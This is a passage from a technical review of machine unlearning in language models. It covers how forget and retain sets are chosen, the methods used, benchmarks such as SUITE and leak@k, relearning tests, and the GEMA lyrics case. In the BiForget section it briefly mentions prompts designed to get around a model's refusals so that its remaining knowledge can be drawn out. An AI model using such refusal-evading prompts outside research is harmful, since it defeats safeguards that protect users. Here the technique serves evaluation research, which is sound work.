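In their main test, Jha and colleagues searched part of a pretraining corpus with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the keywords they share with a query. They cut the best matches for each requested work into 200-character windows and used these as the forget set. The retain set was Wikipedia text. The erasure method was SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version.

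Across six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21.4% in the requested works and 23.4% in other works. Two other searches, one for exact matches instead of keywords, gave similar averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell by 28.9% in the requested works and 51.2% in the others. Because the benchmark contains far more works than any request covers, that model lost about 170 extractable passages from the requested works and about 5,700 from the others.

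The corpus came from the training of the Olmo 3 models, so it was only a stand-in for the other four models' real training data. This may have mattered, because the larger Olmo was the only model that consistently lost more in the requested works (43.1% against 30.8% with BM25). But the smaller Olmo hardly changed.

The researchers then removed the difficulty of searching by testing a curator that knew which passages the evaluation would use and put all of them in the forget set. Extractable passages fell by 99.4% in the requested works, but also by 86.3% in the others. Accuracy on questions about the works' contents fell by 6.5 percentage points on average. In Qwen3 with eight billion weights, it fell by 21.9 points from a starting accuracy of only about 35%. Average accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 15.9 points.

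To find out how much the results depended on SimNPO, they also used the forget sets with RMU and UNDIAL on three of the models. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own original predictions, except that the next word of the forget text gets a lower score.

| Forget set | Method | Passages lost, requested works | Passages lost, other works | Change on six ability tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
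| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Known test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Known test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Known test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With UNDIAL, keyword search worked almost as well as using the known test passages, so the search had found enough text to suppress the songs and books. SimNPO was much less effective with the keyword search results than with the known passages. Part of that difference may come from extra training steps, because the researchers kept the number of passes fixed and the known passages made a larger forget set, with at least 8,000 windows per model compared with about 2,400 to 3,000 from keyword search. No combination of method and forget set preserved the other works.

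If the model can no longer recite other hit songs, perhaps only its users will mind, and the songs' publishers might welcome the change. Being unable to quote an old public-domain book is a clearer loss.

The retain set probably contributed to the damage. It consisted of the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages in every run, so a model that stopped reciting lyrics of any kind would satisfy both the forget loss and the retain loss. In theory, one example from just outside the scope can rule out a broader reading, and training on near neighbours has helped in other experiments. But Jha and colleagues held the retain set constant to isolate the effect of the forget set, so their results do not show how well the erasure would have worked with other songs in the retain set. *GRACE* (2026) chooses both sets together. Starting from a few examples that bring out the unwanted behaviour, it selects a small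 forget set and a small retain set from a mixed training corpus.

### Deleting only part of the unwanted data

A developer who has found all the unwanted data may want to keep some of it because it also teaches the model useful things. Distributional unlearning, a method from Allouah and colleagues, treats the unwanted and wanted data as two distributions. The developer supplies samples of both and sets the required removal α and the permitted harm ε, and the method selects which examples to delete. In its simplest form, it averages the wanted examples and deletes the unwanted ones farthest from that average first. The developer then retrains the model on what is left.

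To halve a model's accuracy on cats in CIFAR-10, the best ranking had to remove half of the cat photographs, while random deletion had to remove 80%. The saving was much smaller for a classifier of toxic comments, where the unwanted data were comments with common swear words. To halve the share of these comments that the classifier detected, the best ranking had to remove 85% of them, and random deletion had to remove them all. Allouah and colleagues write in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, the published version of the paper, that a domain's influence often lies in a small subset of its data, which fits the cat results better than the swear-word results.

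They also prove a guarantee for the best model h that one could train on the edited data:

$$\text{extra loss of } h \text{ on the unwanted data}\;\ge\;\alpha-\delta$$

The extra loss is how much worse h predicts the labels of the unwanted data than the best model for those data. The quantity δ measures how different the unwanted inputs are from the inputs in the edited data. If the unwanted inputs look unusual but follow the same labelling rule as everything else, δ can be as large as α, which makes the guarantee vacuous. A model could then learn the rule from the remaining data and apply it to the unwanted inputs.

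Deleting the most distant examples first also leaves the borderline ones in place. For the Challenger request, the method would remove the passages that least resemble other writing about spaceflight, but it might keep a general history of the shuttle programme that includes a page on the accident. This limits over-removal, but a model can learn the date of the disaster from that one page.

### Asking the model what it knows

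Searching and deleting both require access to training data. BiForget, a method from Xu, Du and colleagues' *From Domains to Instances* (2026), instead has the model generate its own forget set. The developer first chooses whether to target a whole subject, such as Harry Potter (the domain level), or a particular statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old" (the instance level). In both cases, Xu and colleagues want the forget set to cover every text that carries the same information, even texts that never appeared in the training data.

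When the target is a domain, the developer supplies little more than its name. The model lists characters and concepts, then writes passages and questions about each one, while a classifier removes anything outside the domain. The process stops when new text no longer adds much variety. A second stage looks for knowledge that ordinary prompts miss, using prompts designed to get around the model's refusals and a statistical test for memorized text. When the target is an instance, the model only rewrites the given statement in many ways.

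Given only the name "Challenger disaster", the model would probably mention the booster seal. The classifier's boundary determines whether Columbia also ends up in the forget set, so the developer should read the generated text before using it.

Xu and colleagues tested the approach on dangerous biology with RMU and a Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 71.1% to 26.5% with the model-written forget set, compared with 28.4% with the benchmark's official set. It also kept more general knowledge, scoring 62.7% on MMLU instead of 59.1%. On computer security, the official set worked better, reducing accuracy to 26.3% instead of 28.6%. They think this happened because the model that wrote the forget set knew less about computer security, which made the set less accurate.

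Gradient ascent with a retain loss destroyed much of the knowledge the model should have kept, even with a better forget set. When the target was Harry Potter, the model scored 20.7 on that knowledge with the better forget set and 12.0 with the text of the books. A retrained model scored 74.5.

A model that writes its own forget set can also invent facts. Kim and colleagues measured this for 20 TOFU authors, for whom they knew all 400 question-and-answer pairs the model had learned. They scored each forget set by F1, which combines the share of the real facts it contains with the share of its contents that are real, and is 1 for a perfect match. A set of 4,000 pairs, built in the style of a benchmark that also relies on text from the model, scored only 0.195. Checking for hallucinated facts cut the set their own method produced from 757 pairs to 300 and raised its score. Invented facts matter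 because, in their other experiments, trying to erase facts the model had never learned damaged its knowledge of other authors.

A forget set that covers every wording of the target may still be too narrow if the model can infer the target from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a way to find these supporting facts and add them. A forget set that included supporting facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167, depending on the erasure method, compared with one of the same size (236 examples) that had only the target facts. It also lowered the score for nearby knowledge with all five methods.

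### Confining the effect to the forgotten subject

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai et al., 2025) describes how erasure can spread to words unrelated to the target. Suppose a model has forgotten an imaginary book, *Watermelon on the Moon*, and a user asks in one message who wrote it and where the Eiffel Tower is. The model may fail to answer either question. The forget loss applies to each word of a forget example given the words before it, and treats ordinary words such as "the author of" the same as the title. The model can therefore learn to treat ordinary words as a sign that it shouldn't know the answer.

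Their remedy, scope-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the objective:

$$\min_\theta\; L_u+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\;x_f\in D_f}\big[\ell(y\mid x_f\oplus x;\theta)\big]$$

L_u is the usual sum of forget and retain losses, and x_f ⊕ x is a forget question joined to a retain question. The loss ℓ is low when the model gives the right answer y to the retain question despite the forget question next to it. The weight of this term is η.

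In the tests, about a third of the forget questions contained added phrases with "please". After NPO had removed a tenth of the TOFU authors from a Llama model, its answers to other questions with these phrases contained only 22% of the words in the correct answers. Adding the scope term raised this to 73%, and the model still forgot nearly as much. The results were worse for a Mistral model, where the term also lowered the score on ordinary questions from 58% to 44%.

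The method builds the joined questions from the existing forget and retain sets, so the developer doesn't have to specify anything new. But this also means the method can't mark a limit that those sets don't contain. If the retain set has only questions about the Eiffel Tower and similar subjects, the scope term trains the model to answer those questions when they are joined to one about Challenger, but it doesn't directly protect what the model knows about Columbia.

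### Turning the spread up or down

Some developers want forgetting to spread beyond the forget examples. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) give the example of a face recognition system that must forget a person and might otherwise reconstruct the face from close look-alikes. They built an image classifier that lets the developer adjust how far forgetting spreads.

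The forget set contains one class in one style, such as sketches of tigers. For every retain picture x, the software calculates how much it resembles the forget pictures:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{\lVert S(\phi(x)-\mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi(x)-\mu\rVert^2}$$

Here φ(x) is a separate image network's description of the picture as a list of numbers, and μ is the average description. The matrix S keeps only the five main directions in which the forget pictures vary. The weight ranges from 0, when none of a picture's difference from the average lies along these directions, to 1, when all of it does. An extra loss then makes the classifier forget each retain picture in proportion to its weight. The developer sets the strength of this loss and decides whether it can apply to other classes or only to tigers in photographs, paintings and clip art.

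With the strength at 3 and other classes included, the classifier got 96.1% of tiger sketches wrong, and its accuracy on the retain data fell from 96.0% to 77.9%. With the strength at 0, it still got 73.6% of the sketches wrong, and retain accuracy was 82.8%. Much of the spread therefore comes from features that the classes share inside the network, and changing the strength can't prevent it. Training only the last parts of the network left retain accuracy higher, at 92.1%, but the classifier then forgot only 60.6% of the sketches.

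The similarity measure also predicts the damage poorly. Tigers and lions are each other's nearest neighbours, with a similarity of about 0.55 in both directions. Yet forgetting tigers lowered accuracy on lions by 75%, while forgetting lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%. Ahmed and colleagues therefore describe their setting as a control that can be turned up or down but isn't precise. A developer would have to try several strengths and check accuracy on lions each time.

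### Stating the scope in words

A developer who can describe what to forget may prefer to tell the model directly. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompt a DeepSeek reasoning model with a short description of the scope, such as "author profile". For each forget example, the reasoning model writes an explanation of why the question falls within that scope, followed by a polite refusal. The researchers train the target model to produce both, and add a small amount of gradient difference to weaken the knowledge itself. The target model should then learn to determine whether a new question is in scope.

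The written reasoning seems to help. When the researchers trained on the refusals alone, the model refused more readily, but the quality of its answers to unrelated questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale in a test with TOFU authors.

The wording of the description makes a large difference. In another test, the researchers kept the same forget set but replaced "author profile" with "personal information". The model then refused to say what year the first iPhone came out, on the grounds that the release was a milestone belonging to an individual or organization. The researchers also scored how specific the model's answers to unrelated questions were. The score was 8.61 before the erasure, 4.23 after erasure with the narrower description, and 2.31 with the broader one. It dropped further, to 1.17, when the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors.

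Liao and colleagues also had the DeepSeek model judge the results. Their scores for forgetting reward a clear and helpful refusal, so a model could score well while still holding the knowledge. They also counted refusals to answer questions about real authors as successful forgetting, although the forget set contained only fictional authors. Ren and colleagues instead used TOFU's questions about real authors to check that the model could still answer them, so they counted such refusals as damage. The two papers could differ on this because "author profile" covers real novelists as well as invented ones.

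## Measuring under-removal and over-removal

If a model refuses to discuss real novelists after forgetting fictional ones, a test can count the refusal as success or as damage. So someone has to decide in advance which questions the model should stop answering and which it should still answer. Peleg and colleagues did this for four topics in SUITE, a benchmark released in July 2026. The topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's legal guardianship.

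### Many questions about one fact

They broke each topic into 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as the 73 seconds. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question also asks for the fact but describes the topic without naming it, so the model first has to work out which event is meant. The training data include direct and reverse questions, but indirect ones appear only in the test.

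Each question comes with ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so a method can't score well just by learning one model's phrasing. The researchers also ask each question with three retain questions in front of it, which encourages the model to answer. Another language model judges whether each answer reveals the fact.

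A fact counts as forgotten only if no answer reveals it. Let Q_i be all the queries about fact i, and let J(q) be 1 if the answer to query q reveals the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The share of facts that someone can still draw from the model is then

$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\;\max_{q\in Q_i}J(q)$$

An average over queries would be a much weaker test. If a model reveals the 73 seconds in reply to one wording in 50, it fails only 2% of the queries about that fact, but anyone who uses that wording gets the answer.

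The rule covers only the wordings someone thought to include. When Peleg and colleagues added French and Spanish queries, role-play and other tricks, the share of facts revealed rose by at most two percentage points. But *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model from which facts were erased in English. It passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same questions were in Hindi's own script.

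Supplying the start of an answer can also bring back the rest. In their work on relearning, Yoon and colleagues asked a model for an author's name that had been erased from it and began the reply themselves, up to the word "is". The model completed the reply with the erased name about 90% of the time.

### Retain questions at graded distances

SUITE sorts its questions about related subjects into 16 tiers by distance from the target. Tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Higher tiers cover Columbia and its loss, then other accidents and space missions. Erasure methods can train on some of the questions in tiers 0 to 10. The test uses different questions from those tiers and all the questions in tiers 11 to 15.

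Separate questions test whether the model has lost unrelated knowledge. One set uses the same sentence form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Another set shares words with them, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. A third set covers general knowledge, such as when Julius Caesar died.

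For all of these, SUITE reports average accuracy instead of the worst case. An average makes sense here because a model may get a single question about the shuttle wrong for reasons unrelated to the erasure, whereas a single leak can expose a secret.

### What an older kind of test missed

To test how much these additions matter, Peleg and colleagues built a dataset modeled on LKF, an earlier benchmark about lesser-known historical facts. The new dataset has only direct forget questions, and its retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5. They used it to erase the Challenger disaster from a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights, then tested the results with SUITE.

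| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions | Facts revealed by any question | Accuracy on the shuttle itself (tier 0) | Accuracy on same-form questions | Accuracy on shared-word questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92% | 100% | 44% | 36% | 70% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% | 34% | 56% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 0% | 6% | 42% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 36% | 70% |

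After RMU, direct questions revealed only one of the 25 facts, but reverse questions still revealed all of them. After NPO, reverse questions still revealed 92% of the facts. Gradient difference removed far more, but the model could no longer answer any question about the shuttle's other history. Its accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 86% to 64%.

RMU removed both too little and too much. The model could still reveal every fact about the disaster but had lost everything it knew about the shuttle's other flights. The researchers noticed that it broke down whenever it read "Challenger" with a capital letter, but not when the word was in lower case. Reverse questions don't contain the name, which probably explains why the model answered them so well. It had learned to react to a word rather than to forget the facts, and a test with only direct questions wouldn't show the difference.

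The older kind of test also overstated what the model kept, because it reused the retain questions from training with slightly different wording. After NPO, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on these reworded spaceflight questions but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions from the same tiers.

### Training on the finer examples

The researchers then repeated the erasure with SUITE's own training data, which include reverse questions and retain questions from tier 0. With gradient difference, average accuracy on all the retain questions was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% after training on the older kind of data and 51.1% before erasure. The share of facts revealed by at least one question fell from 16% to 4%. With NPO, that share fell from 96% to 12%, but accuracy on the retain questions hardly changed.

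Better examples don't help every method. RMU still failed, because for every fact, at least one question got the model to reveal it, even though its retained accuracy was 49.8%.

Part of the improvement may come from tuning. For the SUITE runs, the researchers chose each method's settings by its SUITE scores on the Challenger topic, but tuned the other runs with the older kind of test. They later used the SUITE settings to erase all four topics one after another, which is a fairer trial. Gradient difference left 38% of the facts available on average, and accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44.0% to 17.3%.

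JensUn++, the researchers' own method, did better in that trial, leaving 3% of the facts and lowering accuracy on tier 0 only to 38.7%. The method trains the model to refuse forget questions and to keep its original output probabilities on retain questions. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and has an upper limit. The software also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither loss dominates.

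In half of the training cases, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the rest, it follows the first few words of the old answer, so the model learns to stop partway through an answer. When the researchers left out these delayed refusals, questioning the model still revealed 48% of the Challenger facts, although the training loss had fallen below one millionth. The model had learned to refuse the training questions almost perfectly without forgetting the answers.

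A clear refusal and nonsense can get the same forget score, so an evaluator has to count nonsense separately. After the four erasures, 84.1% of the gradient difference model's replies to forget questions were nonsense, compared with 25.3% for NPO and none for JensUn++. A language model labeled the replies, and its labels differed from those of human readers on only 4 of 278 replies.

### Testing text derived from the forget set

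SUITE took a lot of preparation for each topic. In December 2025, Jia and colleagues proposed an automatic stress test that needs only the original model and the forget set. Their method, proximal surrogate generation, generates sentences that a model could learn from the forget set but that look quite different from it.

The software first trains a copy of the original model on the forget set. It then has the model continue a forget sentence and rephrases the result several times, each time pushing it away from the forget set in the model's internal representation. It keeps the final sentence only if

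- the extra training made the sentence more likely, by at least as much as for the bottom quarter of forget sentences
- the original model finds it reasonably fluent
- its distance from the 100 nearest forget sentences is at least 1.5 times the usual distance between forget sentences.

About 100 such sentences are enough for the test. The researchers erased a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and the WMDP biology texts from three language models, using NPO and RMU. That gave 18 erased models. They scored each one with seven common metrics, such as how probable a sentence is and how easily an adversarial prompt can make the model repeat it. For each metric, they compared the average on the derived sentences with the average on the forget set, and counted a disagreement when

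$$\left|\frac{\bar m_{\text{derived}}-\bar m_{\text{forget}}}{s}\right|>0.5$$

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores.

The metrics disagreed in 77 of the 126 comparisons, or 61.1%. In 68 of the 77, the derived sentences appeared less thoroughly forgotten. Disagreements were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by biology (22 of 42) and toxic comments (17 of 42).

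Someone who asks a developer to delete a novel has named that text, not everything a reader might learn from it, so one could object that the derived sentences lie outside the request. Jia and colleagues reply that language models generalize by design, and that requests based on copyright or safety often aim at the knowledge as well as the wording. They accept that the test doesn't apply when the request covers only particular data, such as someone's personal details.

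This reply justifies testing beyond the forget set when the request is broad, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is in scope, because a model probably also learns stock phrases of the genre from a fantasy novel. The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. In one topic analysis, 63% of the derived sentences fell outside every topic in the novel. When the researchers added the other novels for comparison, 90% fell into groups dominated by the novel they had erased.

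The comparison also uses only scores from after the erasure. A model wrote the derived sentences, and they had to pass a fluency check, so some may have been more probable than the forget set even before the erasure. Scoring both sets before the erasure as well would show how much each had changed. Until someone does that, a disagreement between the two sets' scores is a good reason to read the sentences and decide which ones the request covers.

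### Removing facts that appear on both sides

A test can also make an erasure look worse than it is. The forget and retain sets in the news part of MUSE both mention that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472. A model retrained without the forget set would still learn the date from the retain set, but the benchmark could score a correct answer as a failure to forget.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built LUCID, a tool to find such cases. It converts the forget set and the retain set into lists of simple facts, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts". It deletes every fact from the forget list that also appears on the retain list, then uses a language model to write roughly four questions about each remaining fact.

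LUCID removed 31.7% of the facts from the news forget set and 33.7% from the Harry Potter forget set. Leaving them in raised the score for overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 19.7% to 26.1%. MUSE has only 100 questions for each set, which cover 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the Harry Potter facts. LUCID generated 69,609 questions for the news set and 111,855 for the Harry Potter set.

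LUCID deletes a fact only if both lists contain the same entities and relation, so it can miss a shared fact that the two sets express differently. It also misses facts that appear elsewhere in the training data but not in the retain set. Deleting shared facts is right when the aim is to match a retrained model, but it would be a mistake for dangerous knowledge, because a harmful instruction is still harmful even if a retained textbook includes it.

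### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most benchmarks switch this off and always take the most probable word. They can therefore miss an answer the model was supposed to forget but would still give once in 100 attempts.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k answers to the same question:

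$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

S_j scores answer j from 0, if it reveals nothing, to 1, if it reveals the target. When each answer either reveals the target or doesn't, they generate n answers, count the c that reveal it, and estimate leak@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers, picked at random from n answers, reveals the target. If only one of 200 answers reveals it, leak@1 is 0.5%, but leak@128 is 64%.

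They tested a Llama model with one billion weights on TOFU. An answer counted as revealing if it implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model had never read about these authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some questions, such as those about the field an author writes on, must be easy to guess. Only the difference of about 0.12 between NPO's score of 0.745 and the retrained model's score therefore suggests that knowledge remains.

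RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. The resulting model hardly ever gives a correct answer, even by luck, so it is further from the retrained model than the NPO model is. A developer who wants to be sure that a secret never appears may see that as an advantage.

Measured leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. When the researchers restricted the model to the most probable words that together made up 20% of the probability, leakage hardly rose with k. A developer should therefore measure leakage with the settings that users will have.

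### Suppressed or removed

A model may give none of the forgotten answers in these tests and still hold the information. Relearning tests check for this by training the model a little further and seeing whether the answers return. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an early study of this kind, required that the new training data not contain the answers to the test questions. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that further training still adds new information to the model, so a better score may reflect what it has just learned.

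Addressing the objection requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birth cities of 108 invented people and chose 48 of those people to forget. One version, used for this comparison, never learned about the 48. In another, Kaleem applied NPO only to the upper layers, so the lower layers still encoded the cities exactly as before.

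Both versions rarely gave the right city. Kaleem compared them using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher in one model than in the other. A value of 0.5 means the models look the same. For ordinary and reworded questions, it was between 0.51 and 0.58, so one could hardly distinguish hidden knowledge from no knowledge by the answers.

Kaleem then trained each version on the cities of half of the 48 people and tested it on the other half. A control run used people the models had never learned about, to account for the general effect of the training. The version with hidden knowledge improved more, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.80.

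Two kinds of internal test gave opposite results for ordinary NPO and RMU. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts the city from a model's activations, did about as poorly on the erased models as on the model that had never learned the cities. The relearning test still distinguished the erased models from that model, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. Fast relearning doesn't prove that the facts are intact because, as Kaleem suggests, the weights may only still be close to values that encode them. The models were also tiny by current standards, and each fact was a single word.

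A good average score does not guarantee that an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. The method whose accuracy came closest to retraining on the standard measures had one of the largest gaps after partial relearning.

In SUITE, further training raised the share of Challenger facts that JensUn++ revealed from 0% to 16% in a version whose refusals began with "Unfortunately", and from 8% to 48% in a version without that word. Suppression gives little protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone can retrain it, but it may be enough for a model that people can use only through a company's website.

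### Choosing the baseline

Kaleem also found that every erased model gave the correct city a lower probability than the model that had never learned it. For RMU, the average log-probability was about 8 lower, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 3,000 in probability. A model with no information about a person would not give that person's true birthplace an unusually low probability. Someone with such a model for comparison could therefore tell from the output probabilities alone that the fact had been erased.

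Unlearning can remove too much knowledge of the target. The method in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) lowered accuracy on the forget set well below that of retrained models, which is over-removal by the example-level standard.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for near neighbours. Let A be a model's accuracy on questions about the shuttle itself. The total loss can be split into two parts:

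$$A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{erased}}=(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}})+(A_{\text{retrained}}-A_{\text{erased}})$$

Many articles that describe Challenger's flights also describe its destruction, so retraining without those articles would also lower accuracy on the flights. By the retraining standard, only the loss beyond that is over-removal. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy is 44% in the original model, 32% after retraining and 28% after erasure. Erasure has lowered accuracy by 16 points, but only the 4 points below the retrained model are over-removal.

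Accuracy on neighbours can also improve after retraining. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) removed one class of pictures from CIFAR-10 and tested the 2% of retained test pictures closest to that class. The original model classified 57.8% of them correctly and the retrained model 81.1%, presumably because the retrained model could no longer confuse them with the missing class. An unlearning method that left accuracy at 57.8% would seem harmless compared with the original model but would be 23 points worse than retraining. The two models' accuracy on all retained pictures differed by less than one point, so the overall average would not reveal that gap.

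In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) use retraining as the baseline to separate these harmless changes from real damage. After they removed the nines from a collection of handwritten digits, the digits most similar to nines lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. For gradient ascent in linear regression, they show that the extra squared error on a retained example grows roughly with the square of its overlap with the forgotten one.

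They also suggest a substitute for retraining that takes little compute. A small network trained only on the retained examples nearest to the forget set can estimate what a retrained model would predict there. They use its predictions to guide the erasure, but an evaluator could perhaps also use them as a rough baseline.

SUITE compares erased models with the original instead of a retrained one. A retrained model might also have shown some of the drop from 44% to 0% on questions about the shuttle. It would be very unlikely to show the whole drop, because some writing about the shuttle's earlier flights predates the accident or doesn't mention it.

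The original model may be the better baseline if the developer is setting a policy instead of deleting data. A company that wants its model to stop discussing the disaster but keep everything else has no reason to accept losses just because retraining would cause them.

Certifying an erasure without a retrained model is difficult. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested a procedure for doing this, which certified an erasure in a third of cases and declined to give a verdict in the rest. Suppressing the answers by a fixed amount defeated its checks in a quarter of cases.

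### A scorecard for the Challenger request

A developer could report the result of an erasure in a table like this one. The figures are from the test in which Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ and SUITE's training data to erase only the Challenger disaster from the Llama model.

| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| **Should fall** | | |
| Facts revealed by any question | 100% | 0% |
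| Facts revealed after relearning | – | 16% |
| **Should stay the same** | | |
| Other facts about the shuttle Challenger (tier 0) | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Related subjects (tiers 1 to 10) | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| More distant subjects (tiers 11 to 15) | 64.8% | 65.6% |
| Same sentence form, different subject | 36% | 32% |
| Shared words, different subject | 70% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 88% |
| Average of all retain questions | 51.1% | 50.5% |
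| **Quality of replies to forget questions** | | |
| Gibberish | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 8 points both on the shuttle itself and on questions with shared words. Small gains on more distant subjects nearly made up for these losses, so the average fell by only 0.6 points, which alone would make the erasure look almost harmless.

A fuller scorecard would include leak@k and a third column for the retrained model or the best available substitute. If the request concerned a song or a novel, the first row could count extractable passages, as CleanSlate does.

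The table should also give the number of questions behind each figure. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, so the drop from 44% to 36% is a difference of two answers and could easily be chance. At an accuracy of around 40%, the standard error is about 10 points with 25 questions and about 2.5 points with 400. A developer checking whether the model still remembers the shuttle's other flights therefore needs many more questions about them.

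## Setting the scope for different kinds of request

A scorecard can show how much an erasure removed and how much it damaged, but someone still has to judge whether the result is acceptable given the purpose of the request. A songwriter and a person hiding from a stalker may each give a developer a few examples of what to forget, but they need different things removed, and different people are harmed if the developer gets the scope wrong.

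### Removing data and preventing outputs

A requester may want the developer to remove the influence of certain training data, or to stop the model from producing certain outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call these removal and suppression, and argue that neither guarantees the other. A model retrained without any document that contains a certain phone number still learns what phone numbers look like, so it could produce that number. A model that refuses to give the number may still hold it in its weights.

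The image generator CommonCanvas is an example of removal without suppression. Its developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings. The model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs of the character. In the terms of concept-level removal, the developers left out only part of S^full. Leaving out the photographs too might have removed Mickey Mouse, but it would have meant discarding lawful pictures that nobody had complained about.

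Inference is harder to prevent. Suppose a developer deletes every record about one patient but keeps those of similar people who consented. A user who types in the patient's address and age may still get a correct guess about the patient's health.

Later work has partly overcome the limits that Bogen and colleagues described in 2024. They wrote that removal can't target a pattern spread across many documents. Triantafillou and colleagues have since defined a reference model for that aim, but it helps only developers who can find the documents. Bogen and colleagues also expected little technical progress soon. JensUn++ has since removed all 25 Challenger facts from a small model with little damage, but further training brought some of them back. No method that Jha and colleagues tested could thoroughly suppress 50 works without also suppressing many others.

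### A copyrighted work

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for a chorus or a first verse, with web search off, and received recognizable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines. GEMA won most of the case in November 2025, and the court issued separate orders against copies in the model and copies in its answers (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

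The judges held that the model contained copies of the lyrics because simple prompts could make it produce them. It didn't matter that the lyrics were spread over many parameters, as information is in some image files. They added that something can be a copy even if people need full access to the parameters to extract it. On that reasoning, a model that has only learned to refuse requests for lyrics could still contain an unlawful copy.

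The test for the answers is whether original elements of the lyrics remain recognizable. Four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", 15 words in all, met this test despite the invented lines around them. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers, and demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle whose solutions spelled out lines from two of the songs. The judges accepted that a user who steers the model this way might become responsible for the result, but GEMA had asked far simpler questions.

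Copyright doesn't protect the facts or ideas in a song, so Jha and colleagues write that suppressing a work shouldn't require erasing its author, plot, genre or cultural context. Some uses of a song's words, such as parody, are also lawful, but Bogen and colleagues point out that no erasure method can tell a parody from a copy that replaces the original. Songwriters lose control of their work and perhaps licence fees if the developer removes too little, but removing too much deprives critics, teachers and other writers of material that the songwriter has no right to withhold.

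A song's lyrics appear in many places, so this request needs concept-level removal. But the concept is very narrow, covering only the song's wording wherever it appears.

OpenAI had asked for six months to comply, the time it said it needed to train a new model. The judges refused because OpenAI had known about the complaint for over a year and could have trained one in that time. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, stresses that the decision concerns only the nine lyrics.

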